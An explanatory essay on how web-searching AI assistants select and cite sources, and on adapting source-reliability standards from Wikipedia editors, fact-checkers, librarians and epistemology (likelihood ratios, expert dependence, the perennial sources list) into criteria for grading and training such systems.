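# Source reliability standards from Wikipedia editors, fact-checkers and librarians as criteria for AI systems

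## How AI systems that search the web choose and cite sources

A retrieval-using system is a language model that looks up documents or web pages and answers from them, usually with citations. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity all do this when a question requires it. What a language model learns in training stops at a cutoff date, so it can miss later changes, such as a company's new chief executive. A search supplies newer text, and citations let readers check the answer against the cited pages. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a study of 112,000 answers from ten models, starts from the observation that users rarely make this check, so the system's choice of pages mostly goes unexamined.

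Early designs, called retrieval-augmented generation, retrieved documents once and then wrote an answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes agentic search, a later approach in which the model searches in a loop. After reading each batch of results, the model issues another query, selects documents or answers.

### One question, followed through

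In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), Walters, Chen and Toni of Imperial College London asked a commercial model with web search to check the claim "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal." The prompt gave the date as 8 August 2026, and Enrique Lores had taken over as CEO on 1 March. The model ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and replied that the claim was accurate, citing PayPal's own website.

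Any step that makes one page more likely than another to shape the answer involves a judgement about sources, whether explicit or not. The PayPal question went through several such steps, although nothing in that record looks like an explicit judgement of a source.

The system first decides whether to search at all or rely on the model's memory. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on Claude, lists recent news, current prices and facts about people or organisations that may have changed as cases for searching, and established facts and mathematics as cases for answering directly. Developers can use standing instructions to change how readily the model searches, or cap the number of searches. A single-fact question typically takes one to three searches, and a comparison ten or more. Memory is a poor source for recent changes. Walters and colleagues tested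 GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, without search on 103 open questions about facts that had changed after its training, and it got 24 right.

The next step is the query, which for PayPal was "site:paypal.com Alex Chriss CEO PayPal leadership". The first term limited the search to the company's own site. This is defensible, since a company knows who runs it, but it excluded newspaper reports of the change. Including the name probably also made the results worse by favouring pages that mention Chriss.

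AI search systems routinely rewrite a user's question before searching. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, captured the data stream behind more than 4,200 ChatGPT answers. In the two settings they studied most closely, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, no query they captured matched the user's wording exactly. When the question was in Chinese, about two thirds of the runs in those settings searched in English only, which strongly affects whose pages can turn up. The slower GPT-5.4 Thinking setting averaged 11.8 queries per answer, and the share of queries restricted to a particular site rose from 25% in the first round of searching to 55% in later rounds. In a guide for website owners, Google gives the example of a user who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The system also searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

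Before the model has any text to read, a search engine ranks the results, and that ranking is also a judgement of sources. Google says that its AI answers draw on the same core ranking and quality systems as ordinary Search, and that other systems block spam. Seo and colleagues found that models from the same provider cited a similar mix of official sites, blogs and company pages, which they take as a sign that the search system determines the mix more than the model does. This remains an inference, because outsiders cannot see how much each contributes.

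Developers can also specify which sources a system may use, and OpenAI's search tool lets them list up to 100 domains to allow or up to 100 to block. The company's sample code for a question about a diabetes drug allows five medical sites, including PubMed and the World Health Organization's, and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. In Anthropic's worked example, however, the model looks up the birth date of the mathematician Claude Shannon and cites Wikipedia. The two examples don't necessarily conflict, because an encyclopedia that anyone can edit may be reliable enough for a birth date but not for information about a drug.

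A model may at first receive little more than titles, addresses and snippets, which are short extracts from each page. It can answer from these or open a page and read more. Luna answered from snippets alone in 53.6% of its search episodes. Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six configurations of freely downloadable models the same ten results for each question. Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% for answers that cited a page the model had opened. That gap could partly reflect which questions lead a model to open pages. A second test is less open to that explanation. On 50 claims about sport, Google's Gemma 4 endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page among the results, and it had opened no page in any of those 14 cases. When the researchers pasted the page into the prompt, it never endorsed the outdated claim.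 A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still failed 8 times with the page in the prompt, down from 16 failures in 49.

In *Anthropic*, a blog post on how that company built its research agent, Willison (2025) quotes its engineers on a problem that human testers noticed. Early versions consistently chose content farms, sites that publish articles in bulk to rank well in search engines, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. The engineers added advice on source quality to the prompt, which helped. Personal blogs count as better sources in this comparison, but Seo and colleagues use them as the standard example of a bad source, at least on a medical question.

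The model must then combine what it has retrieved with what it learned in training, usually without a separate component for doing so. Developers can try to steer this through the prompt. OpenAI asks for "reliable, up-to-date sources" in one of its sample prompts and names peer-reviewed research and health organisations as examples. Without such an instruction, the weighing is implicit in the network's computation. Walters and colleagues studied it with tools that show which answer is ahead at each layer of the network. They used footballers who had changed clubs, and put the old club in the prompt alongside a page that named the new one. When Qwen3-8B failed, the new club led in some of the earlier layers, but the old club overtook it in the final ones. The page therefore had some effect, but too little to change the answer. The method shows where the failure appears but does not establish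 its cause.

Finally, the system writes its answer and cites a minority of the candidate pages. Jiang and colleagues counted an average of 23.5 main candidate pages per answer for GPT-5.5 Instant, with 6.5 pages cited, and 73.5 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with 7.8 cited. The cited counts include supporting pages that users do not always see. To learn how cited pages differ from the rest, they also asked each question 20 times in the Instant settings. Pages were more likely to be cited if they appeared repeatedly, had longer snippets or ranked nearer the top of the results. Publication date hardly helped predict citation. A long snippet is a poor reason to believe a page, though these findings are correlations and the study did not measure credibility.

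A search trajectory is the full record of one answer, including the question, the searches, the retrieved documents, and the final text with its citations. Ordinary users see mainly the final text and citations.

### Correct, grounded and well sourced

The PayPal reply was false but grounded. A statement is grounded if the cited page supports it, and the old article did present Chriss as chief executive. The reply failed on source quality, which is whether the cited page deserves to be believed on the point in question. This failure was unusual because hardly any publisher has more authority on PayPal's management than PayPal. The article was too old, though it would have been a good source for a question about 2025.

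If the model had named Lores and cited the same old article, its answer would have been correct but ungrounded. If it had instead cited an anonymous stock-tip blog that happened to have the name right, the answer would have been correct and grounded, but in a source that nobody should rely on.

A groundedness check, which compares an answer with its cited pages, would by itself pass both the PayPal reply and the one with the blog. The check is still useful. When Walters and colleagues asked open questions and requested a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers pointed to a page that contradicted the answer, and the check would catch those. It cannot catch a bad page that the model has reported accurately. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, looking for answers that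 agree with their cited evidence when that evidence is unreliable or outright disinformation. They therefore rated the cited outlets first, then broke each answer into small statements to test against the cited pages. Readers can hardly see this kind of failure. Seo and colleagues describe two models answering the same medical question, one from a government health agency and the other from a wellness blog, in answers that may look identical.

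Another limit of groundedness is that a model can write a statement from memory and then attach a page that happens to agree with it.

Users want correct answers, but when a question is new, neither the system nor the user has a known answer to check against. The source's reputation is one of the few things either can use to judge whether an answer is correct, so a criterion for sources is worth developing.

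### What grading and training mean

Researchers grade sources at scale with a rubric, which lists criteria and describes what earns each score. *SourceBench* (Jin, Liu et al., 2026) uses eight criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. For author accountability, a page earns a 5 if it has a named author with verifiable credentials, and a 1 if the author's identity is missing or fabricated. Other criteria cover factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, who owns the site, and whether advertisements get in the way of the text.

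Grading thousands of pages by hand is impractical, so researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades another system's output against a rubric. Jin and colleagues had two graduate students grade 45 pages and gave some of those grades to the judge as examples. The judge's scores then differed from the human average by less than 0.6 points on average on seven of the eight criteria, and by 0.91 on freshness. These figures probably overstate how closely the judge matches human graders, because the examples came from the same 45 pages. To score suitability, Seo and colleagues have their judge identify only the subject of the question and the type of publication. A table vetted by specialists converts that pair into a score, so the same blog can pass for a question about cooking and fail for one about medicine.

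Grading leaves the model as it was. To change it, developers can use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scorer gives each one a number, the reward, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. One of the methods that Lin and colleagues describe has the model write several answers to the same question and computes for each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

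Suppose a model answers the PayPal question four times, twice correctly, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat everything it did on the way to the correct answers, including its searches and its choice of pages. If one correct answer came from a regulatory filing and the other from the stock-tip blog, both get +1. The reward doesn't depend on the source, so it doesn't train the model to prefer the filing. Lin and colleagues note that rewards for search agents are often based only on correctness.

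When no answer key exists, developers can train a reward model, which learns to score outputs, often from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then train another model to score higher. A model judge with a rubric can also provide the scores. Either way, the trained model moves towards whatever the scorer rewards, including what it rewards by mistake. If the scorer gives high marks for a named author with impressive credentials, training favours pages that display one, and a scorer that has access only to the page will have difficulty telling an invented expert from a real one.

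### Three professions with standards of their own

People were judging web pages long before language models could search for them, and Wikipedia editors, fact-checkers and librarians have each developed something like a method for doing it.

Wikipedia's editors are mostly volunteers writing under pseudonyms, so readers cannot judge the text by who wrote it. The editors have rules on which published sources may support a statement, so that strangers can check the text. They also keep a public list of often-discussed outlets, rated by consensus.

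Professional fact-checkers often land on unfamiliar sites while working to a deadline, so they must decide quickly whether a site is worth their time. They tend to leave the page early and check other pages to learn who is behind it, a practice known as lateral reading.

Librarians teach students to judge sources that the librarians will never see, so their standard has to be one that students can learn and apply on their own. The best-known checklist is the CRAAP test, which stands for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. Academic librarians in the United States have since added a broader framework for information literacy. Seo and colleagues have already used the CRAAP test in AI evaluation, as one of the two schemes on which they based their suitability table.

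Wikipedia editors, fact-checkers and librarians did not write their standards for a system that sorts through seventy pages to produce one answer, or for a developer who might train a model to score well on them. Which parts of their practice can a developer use to grade, steer or train an AI system? The resulting criteria need to track truth, be clear enough for different graders to apply the same way, and stay reliable once people start building pages to satisfy them.

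## What makes a source criterion sound

A criterion for judging sources may be a rule such as "cite no anonymous blogs", a score on a rubric or a list of approved sites. Pages that meet a sound criterion should be right more often than pages that fail it, and the criterion should suit the kind of claim being checked. Different judges should be able to apply it with the time and money they have and reach the same verdict. It should also keep working once publishers know that it matters.

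### What a report is worth

Probability theory gives the test of truth an exact form. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. When a source asserts the claim, the odds change by this rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the source's report, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would assert it if it were false.

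Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being true, and a newspaper would report it 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 6, so one report raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. A report from a second newspaper with the same rates, whose reporters found the story independently, multiplies the odds by 6 again, to 9, or 90%. A third such report raises them to 54, or 98%.

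The calculation depends on the reports having separate origins, meaning that they do not derive from the same report, dataset or press release. If the other two newspapers reprinted the first one's story, and would have done so whether or not it was true, each reprint has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 60% however many copies there are. An AI system that retrieves sources and treats the copies as separate reports will be far too confident. Researchers have measured this false corroboration in AI systems and found that repetition sways language models.

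How much a source's report should count as evidence depends only on the ratio of the two rates. A small trade newsletter that would report the claim 6% of the time if true and 1% if false deserves as much belief as the newspaper when it does report the claim. A gossip site that prints nearly everything will carry most true stories and most false ones, so its ratio is close to 1. Nobody knows these rates exactly, but a criterion tracks truth to the extent that it picks out sources with high ratios.

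### Fit, agreement, cost and gaming

Reliability depends on the claim, because the two rates describe a source on one kind of claim, topic and period. The outdated PayPal article failed only on the period. If a manufacturer would call its product safe 90% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it is not, its assurance has a ratio of only 1.5 and would raise the probability that the product is safe from 20% to 27%. The same manufacturer's admission of a defect would be strong evidence, because companies rarely admit to defects that do not exist. A single score for the manufacturer would give too much weight to the assurance and too little to the admission.

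A criterion also has to mean the same thing to different judges. Raw agreement can mislead here. Two graders who each pass 90% of pages will agree on 82% of them even if neither looks at a page. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If those two graders agree on 91% of pages, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. It is hard to predict which criteria graders will agree on. Jin and colleagues' model judge disagreed most with the human graders on freshness, which sounds like one of the easier criteria to grade.

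The amount of work a check takes matters even for a machine, because it handles so many pages. ChatGPT's slower setting gathers seventy-odd candidate pages per answer. Three background searches on each would add more than 200 searches, so a developer would have to reserve such a check for a few pages or reuse the results.

Gaming a criterion lowers its likelihood ratio. Suppose that 60% of accurate pages and 10% of inaccurate ones name an author with credentials, which gives the criterion a ratio of 6. Once publishers learn that search systems reward it, half of the inaccurate pages may name such an author, and the ratio drops to 1.2 even though the accurate pages have not changed. A criterion that worked well a year ago can therefore fail now.

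The tests also conflict with each other. Any two graders will agree on whether a web address ends in ".org", and checking is easy, but anyone can register such an address.

### What a layperson can go on

The epistemologist Alvin Goldman studied a similar problem in *Experts* (2001), in which a layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinion of his own on the subject that he trusts. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the layperson might have: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

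Arguments help a layperson less than one would hope, because many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the layperson cannot tell whether they are true. The layperson can still observe how the debate goes. If one expert has an answer to every point and the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, smooth replies are much weaker evidence, since coaching can produce them. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is least trustworthy where there is a lucrative market for it, as in the courts. This is the same gaming problem that arose some years later, when sources could be tailored to search-based chatbots.

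In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) doubts that Goldman's criteria work at all, arguing that a layperson needs expertise to apply each one properly. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Credentials don't settle lasting disputes because both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of campaigners who cast doubt on climate science, and such campaigners have also set up institutions and prizes that resemble the real ones. Levy thinks people use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, so someone who starts out trusting the wrong people will extend that trust just as easily.

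Levy's argument is strongest for the cases he has in mind, long-running disputes in which somebody is working to keep the public confused. Many questions that people put to a search assistant, such as who PayPal's chief executive is, involve no such effort. A language model also isn't quite Goldman's layperson, because it may have enough expertise to assess the argument about a drug trial directly. But expertise won't tell it who took over a company last month, so for that it depends on testimony as much as anyone does. Levy's point about starting trust still applies to any system that begins from a list of approved outlets and judges others by their resemblance to it, because errors in the list will carry into those judgments.

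### Do followers add weight?

Counting heads is an obvious way to choose between two experts. Goldman's objection begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. For two people who assert the same claim, the likelihood ratio splits into two factors:

joint ratio = (first person's ratio) × (chance that the second agrees with the first if the claim is true / chance that the second agrees with the first if it is false)

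A blind follower agrees with the guru every time, so both chances in the second factor are 1 and the follower adds nothing. A follower who agrees only 80% of the time, or 40%, still adds nothing if the rate is the same for true and false claims. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second person adds weight only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. This can happen if they have separate evidence, or if they examined the first person's reasons and were ready to reject them.

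In *When experts disagree* (2007), the philosopher David Coady replied that the principle behind the guru example is not true in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption, and he offers a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the debate, say Goldman assumes that probabilities are fixed, so that a follower's agreement cannot change how far it is rational to trust the expert. Coady gives the example of a weather forecaster. If sensible people who know the forecaster's record repeat the forecast, their agreement seems to be some evidence for it, because people who are bad at forecasting may be good judges of forecasters.

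Coady is right that followers add weight to a forecast if they are known to repeat only good forecasters. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good one, like the newspaper, announces frost 60% of the time when it is coming and 10% of the time when it isn't. A worthless one announces it 40% of the time whatever the weather. On average, the forecaster announces frost 50% of the time when it is coming and 25% when it isn't. The forecast is therefore twice as likely if frost is coming, which raises a prior probability of 20% to only 33%. If the neighbours then repeat the forecast, and the listener knows that they repeat only good forecasters, the probability rises to 60%.

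Goldman's formula gives the same answer, though. Of the forecasters who announce frost, 60% are good when frost is coming and 20% are good when it isn't. From the listener's position, the neighbours are therefore three times as likely to agree with a true forecast as with a false one, and multiplying the odds by 3 raises the probability of frost from 33% to 60%. So the neighbours add information even though they seemed only to repeat the forecast. But once the listener knows that the forecaster is good, a second group of neighbours with the same knowledge adds nothing.

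Jennifer Lackey, another epistemologist, has a different objection. As Alves and Posselt explain it, she distinguishes people who depend on a source blindly from those who do so autonomously. Autonomous followers assess the source's reliability, watch for contrary evidence and compare its statements with what they already believe. She thinks they add weight even if their belief rests entirely on the source. Blind followers add none, but she attributes this to their irrationality and so sees no need for a special principle about dependence.

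Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a case in which everyone is rational. There are two ways to tell a chicken's sex by looking at it, one from its head movements and one from its strut. Each is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. One person uses the first method and says the chicken is female, while millions use the second and say it is male. An onlooker should consider the two equally likely, even if the millions discovered their method separately and never met. They were all bound to give the same verdict, so together they count as one opinion. Barnett proposes that whether a second opinion adds support depends on whether an observer could have predicted it from the first.

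This also handles Lackey's autonomous followers. Barnett describes a student, Chad, who copies another student's exam answer but checks it first, with a 50% chance of catching a mistake. A newspaper that checked a rival's stories equally well would reprint every true story and half of the false ones. Its ratio would be 2, which would raise the 60% in the earlier example to 75%, well short of the 90% that a separately researched report would give. If Chad always checks but never changes an answer, his agreement adds no evidence, and the same is true of an editor who reads all the agency copy and has never rejected any. If Chad only satisfies himself that the other student is reliable, Barnett accepts that this is evidence, but attributes it to Chad's favourable assessment and not to the copied answer, since the assessment would count just as much if Chad missed the exam.

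Lackey's distinction usefully describes what a good follower does, but it does not remove the need to discount for dependence, because the chicken experts fully meet her standard of autonomy. Two more of Barnett's cases bear on web pages. In one, Chad copies an answer but rolls a die and reverses the answer on a six. He can no longer be predicted with certainty and is still right more often than not, but he adds nothing for someone who has seen the original. Differences between two pages are therefore poor evidence that they have separate origins. In the other case, a student adopts the majority answer of three friends. She may be more reliable than any of them, and an excellent choice if you can ask only one person, but she adds nothing to the three answers. The same is true of a good summary article and the reports it summarises.

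The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that when the origins are unknown, a judge may treat experts as independent until there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field often share influences. For web pages, which are easy to copy, Goldman's caution seems the better default. Levy adds that some dependence among scientists is healthy, and that outsiders can rarely tell how much is too much. Shared origins are often easier to detect in news, since a shared agency credit or an identical quotation can reveal them.

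### Record, procedure and reputation

Nobody can look up a source's likelihood ratio, so people who judge sources use proxies for it: the source's record (how often it has been right), its procedures (how it gathers, checks and corrects what it publishes) and its reputation (what other people think of it).

Goldman thought that track records might be the layperson's best evidence. Someone who cannot judge an expert's present statement would seem unable to judge the past ones either, but Goldman answers that a statement only experts can judge at first can become one that anyone can check. In 2000 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. An expert who keeps getting such things right is unlikely to be guessing, particularly when there are thousands of possible answers.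 Experts with proven records can then train or vouch for others, which gives laypeople some reason to trust experts whom nobody has tested.

Analysts can also produce a record on purpose. In the Classical Model, a method for combining expert judgements on risk, they ask experts some questions whose answers are known or soon will be. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe 33 professional studies in which 320 experts made 3,777 such assessments, or about a dozen each. A developer could test web sources similarly by checking old articles against what later became known.

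A track record is a fair proxy for reliability if the new claim resembles the old ones and the outcomes were clear. *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts* (2024), a chapter on the psychology of expertise, describes true experts as having had long practice in regular learning environments. That description fits a forecaster of tomorrow's weather better than a commentator on the next decade. Levy points out that even a good record may be evidence of the wrong skill. New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit them, but hardly that the old ones needed replacing. Experts still dispute what counted as success with COVID lockdowns. A new publication has no record, and an established one can be sold, in which case its record was earned under a previous owner.

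Procedures are the better guide when a claim is new and its outcome is unknown. They are a fair proxy if they would catch the kind of error in question and the source follows them. A corrections page with dated corrections is better evidence than a statement that the publisher values accuracy. Peer review may catch a faulty statistical method but miss invented data.

American courts have moved some way from judging scientific testimony by reputation towards judging it by procedure. Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993 the governing test was whether the principle behind the testimony had gained "general acceptance" in its field. The Supreme Court then made general acceptance one of four criteria, which also included peer review and publication.

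Reputation is usually the easiest of the three to look up, and Wikipedia's editors rely on it heavily. Goldman distinguishes it from actual expertise, calling someone a reputational expert if they are widely believed to be an expert, whether or not the belief is true. Reputation is a fair proxy when the people who hold the opinion know the source's record or procedures and did not simply take the opinion from one another. Coady's sensible neighbours meet the first condition. Citation counts are a convenient measure of esteem among researchers, but Levy notes that they may also reflect whom a research community has decided to ignore.

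A little evidence suggests that experts' reputations can be a poor guide to their accuracy. Knowledge (XXG), which appears to be a copy of a Wikipedia article and is therefore a weak source, mentions a few studies in which experts' rankings of one another correlated negatively with their measured performance. In another comparison, giving more weight to frequently cited experts worked about as well as weighting all experts equally. The article describes the data on mutual ratings as sparse, and those data concern individual experts on technical questions, so they justify only caution about relying on reputation.

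### Two meanings of "independent"

Wikipedia editors call a source independent if it has no stake in what it reports. Philosophers in the debate over followers use the word to mean something closer to separate origin. Sources can have either property without the other. Twenty newspapers that print a drug company's press release may have no stake in the drug, but their reports all come from the company, which does have one. Two companies that sell the same type of drug may each run a trial with its own patients. Their results have separate origins, but both companies have a stake in a favorable result.

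A source's stake in a claim makes its report weaker evidence, because the source is more likely to assert the claim even if it is false. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors and 5% of studies with company sponsors. The gap does not prove distortion, since companies may choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. Either way, a company-sponsored study without an unfavourable conclusion is weak evidence for the drug, because 95% of company-sponsored studies lack one.

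When several reports share an origin, the first keeps its value but the later ones add nothing, so the judge needs to trace the copies back to the original and assess it. When a source has a stake in the matter, the judge instead needs to find someone who doesn't.

The two problems can also combine. Five companies with the same interest may run separate trials that are all biased in the same direction, for instance because they compare the drug with a weak alternative. Their errors are then related even though no company copied another, like those of the chicken experts who share a method. Multiplying the five ratios would overstate the evidence. Goldman considers a bias that runs through a whole field more serious than an individual's financial interest, partly because it is so hard for outsiders to see.

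## Wikipedia's rules for judging sources

English Wikipedia's editors settle arguments by looking at the published source, because they can't settle them by asking which editor knows the subject best. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check that a statement comes from a reliable source. Even an editor who is certain that something is true must find a reliable source that has already published it.

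An editor who adds a statement must be able to cite a source that "directly supports" it, meaning the source contains the information explicitly. This requirement tests groundedness, which editors judge separately from source quality. Anyone may remove a statement that needs a citation and lacks one, but many remain. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023), a study led by Aitolkyn Baigutanova, found that more than 60% of the sentences that needed a reference had one.

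### How an editor weighs a source

The policy calls for "reliable, independent, published sources with a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy". A reputation for fact-checking is a reputation for following a procedure, and editors who disagree about an outlet often point to signs of that procedure, such as an editorial team or published corrections. They usually rank peer-reviewed work highest in history, medicine and science, but they also accept university textbooks, books from respected publishers and reputable newspapers. By "source" they may mean the article, its writer, the publication or the publisher, and any of these can affect their judgment.

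An editor writing about a new diet pill can cite the manufacturer's website for the year the company was founded, because a self-published source may be used for claims about itself as long as they are not unduly self-serving, exceptional or about somebody else. A claim about how well the pill works needs a source with no stake in the pill. Even a newspaper may have a stake in what it covers. Wikipedia's page on independent sources gives the examples of a newspaper covering local businesses that advertise in it and a newspaper covering its own proprietor. If forty newspapers carry the same agency story about the pill, editors count them as a single source, and they treat a lightly rewritten press release as a press release.

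A doctor's blog about the pill is self-published. Editors may use it if independent publishers have already printed the doctor's work in that field, but they do so cautiously, because someone else will probably have published anything important. The report of a clinical trial is a primary source, meaning original material from the people involved, while a review article comparing all the trials is a secondary source. Editors build articles largely on secondary sources, and they may not combine several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. This last rule would be hard to impose on an AI system that retrieves sources, because users often want such conclusions. But the reason for the rule, that someone unqualified may misread raw results, applies to a model too.

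For medical claims, editors prefer recent reviews, meta-analyses and textbooks to single studies. They don't accept preprints (papers released before peer review) or ordinary newspapers as reliable sources.

The rules are also stricter if the editor wants to add that the company's founder is suspected of fraud. Under Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy, editors must immediately remove poorly sourced contentious material about a living person, even if it is flattering, without discussing it first. They may not support such a claim with self-published work by anyone other than that person, even an expert. It makes sense to require more evidence for claims about medicine and living people, even if they are just as likely to be true as other claims, because a mistake about a dose or a crime does more harm than a mistake about a release date.

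Exceptional claims need more evidence because they are unlikely to begin with. The policy requires multiple high-quality sources for them and cites David Hume, who wrote that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. Under the odds rule from the previous section, if the claim that the pill cures diabetes starts with a 1% chance of being true, one report with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises it only to about 6%. Three such reports, researched separately, raise it to 69%, and a fourth raises it to 93%. The policy also lists warning signs, including surprising news that mainstream outlets have not covered, and claims that contradict the prevailing view and whose supporters allege a conspiracy to silence them.

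Editors must then decide how much space each view gets. Under the rule of due weight, they present majority and significant minority views in rough proportion to their prominence in reliable sources, and they may leave out the views of tiny minorities. Prominence depends partly on how many of those sources support a view, so Goldman's worry about followers applies here.

Wikipedia's verifiability policy used to describe its threshold for inclusion as "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiability, and truth*, an essay on the policy by Wikipedia contributors, argues that material must also conform to known facts. Editors can act on that view by agreeing to omit a statement that a newspaper printed, but they cannot add a true statement that no reliable source has published.

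### The perennial sources list

Wikipedia editors kept having the same arguments about the same outlets, so in 2018 they began collecting the results in a list called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*. The list summarises past discussions, most of them from the reliable sources noticeboard, a public forum where editors ask whether a source is good enough to support a particular statement.

A source normally needs either two significant discussions or one request for comment to enter the list. A request for comment is a formal consultation in which any editor can argue for a rating, and someone then assesses the arguments and writes a closing statement. Only a newer request can overturn that statement, unless it is clearly out of date. An ordinary discussion can count as significant with as few as two participants, so the same rating may rest on a handful of remarks or on the arguments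 of more than a hundred editors.

| Rating | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Reliable in most cases within its areas of expertise | Associated Press, BBC |
| No consensus | Editors disagree, or agree that it depends on the case | BuzzFeed, China Daily |
| Generally unreliable | Editors should normally not use it, and never for information about a living person | Discogs, Daily Express |
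| Deprecated | Editors generally prohibit its use, and a filter may warn anyone who tries to cite it | Daily Mail, Baidu Baike |
| Blacklisted | The software blocks links to it unless editors have approved an exception | Breitbart News, Change.org |

These five ratings record different kinds of judgments, so they don't form a single scale. Blacklisting deals mainly with spam and other abuse. For example, editors blacklisted the petition site Change.org because they worried about people canvassing for signatures. "No consensus" often means that editors disagreed about a source, so a developer who converted the ratings to scores from 1 to 5 would mistake disagreement for middling accuracy.

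A rating can also depend on what other sources are available. In 2021 editors narrowly decided against deprecating China Daily, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, because they had few usable sources on Chinese topics. For much the same reason, they allow the news site Daily NK to be used with great caution, even though they consider all sources on North Korea generally unreliable.

The list doesn't approve or ban sources outright. A news organisation that is reliable on politics may not be reliable on philosophy, and editors can cite even a deprecated source for an uncontroversial description of itself. A source's absence from the list doesn't indicate its quality. It may be missing because nobody has questioned it, which can happen when a source is excellent, obviously terrible or focused on a niche subject.

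The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, became the first deprecated source in February 2017. Editors cited its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Later proposals to deprecate a source usually borrow from that wording, according to Wikipedia's page on deprecated sources. Some editors objected that the paper was reliable on certain subjects and might have been better in the past. The Times suggested in an editorial that the decision had more to do with dislike of the Mail's opinions than with accuracy. A formal challenge to the decision failed in 2019.

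People often misread the decision as a ban, according to the Daily Mail's entry in Wikipedia's perennial sources list. Editors may in rare cases cite the Mail about itself, and they may use its old articles in a historical context. They don't trust its website, dailymail.co.uk, as a record of what the paper printed. The address dailymail.com once belonged to the Charleston Daily Mail, an unrelated American paper whose articles Wikipedia still links to. In November 2019 an editor complained on Wikipedia's reliable sources noticeboard that nobody agreed on what deprecation meant or what should follow from it.

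Wikipedia's editors give CNET, an American technology site, three ratings, each for a different period. Red Ventures, a marketing company, bought CNET in October 2020, and executives then pressed staff to write more favourably about advertisers. In November 2022 CNET started using an AI tool that wrote more than 70 finance articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff". More than half later needed corrections, and CNET didn't formally disclose the tool until the news sites Futurism and The Verge exposed it. Wikipedia's editors downgraded CNET in February 2023.

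| Source | Topic | Period | Claim type | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNET | Technology | Before October 2020 | Statements of fact | Generally reliable |
| CNET | Any | October 2020 to October 2022 | News and reviews | No consensus |
| CNET | Any | From November 2022 | Statements about others | Generally unreliable |
| CNET | CNET itself | From November 2022 | Uncontroversial self-description | Usable |

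The bottom row comes from the general rule for unreliable sources and does not appear in CNET's own entry. The third period may need an end date, because the publisher Ziff Davis bought CNET in August 2024. By mid-2025 editors had added a note that the reasons for distrusting the site might no longer apply.

A dataset that keeps only the domain and the colour of its rating reduces all of this to one entry. A system using it would reject a sound 2015 article about a phone if the entry is red, or accept machine-written finance advice if it is green. The dataset also omits the reason for the rating, so nobody can tell from it that a change of owner matters.

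A single score for a whole domain also hides differences between topics and sections. Editors consider the Daily Telegraph generally reliable but have no consensus on its coverage of transgender topics. According to Wikipedia's perennial sources list, the travel site Atlas Obscura's professionally written articles are generally reliable, but its user-written pages about places are not. An Associated Press story stays reliable when a poorly rated site reprints it, but a domain score would give it the site's low rating.

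Researchers have counted different numbers of domains in the list. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*, counted 1,156 in May 2023, while *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of Wikipedia with the AI-written encyclopedia Grokipedia, gives 880. The difference probably comes more from how each team converted entries into domains than from the list getting shorter.

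### Effects on citations, in English and elsewhere

Editors act on the ratings. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* measured how long citations to deprecated or blacklisted sources survived in the year before the source was classified and in the year after. The median lifespan fell by more than two-thirds.

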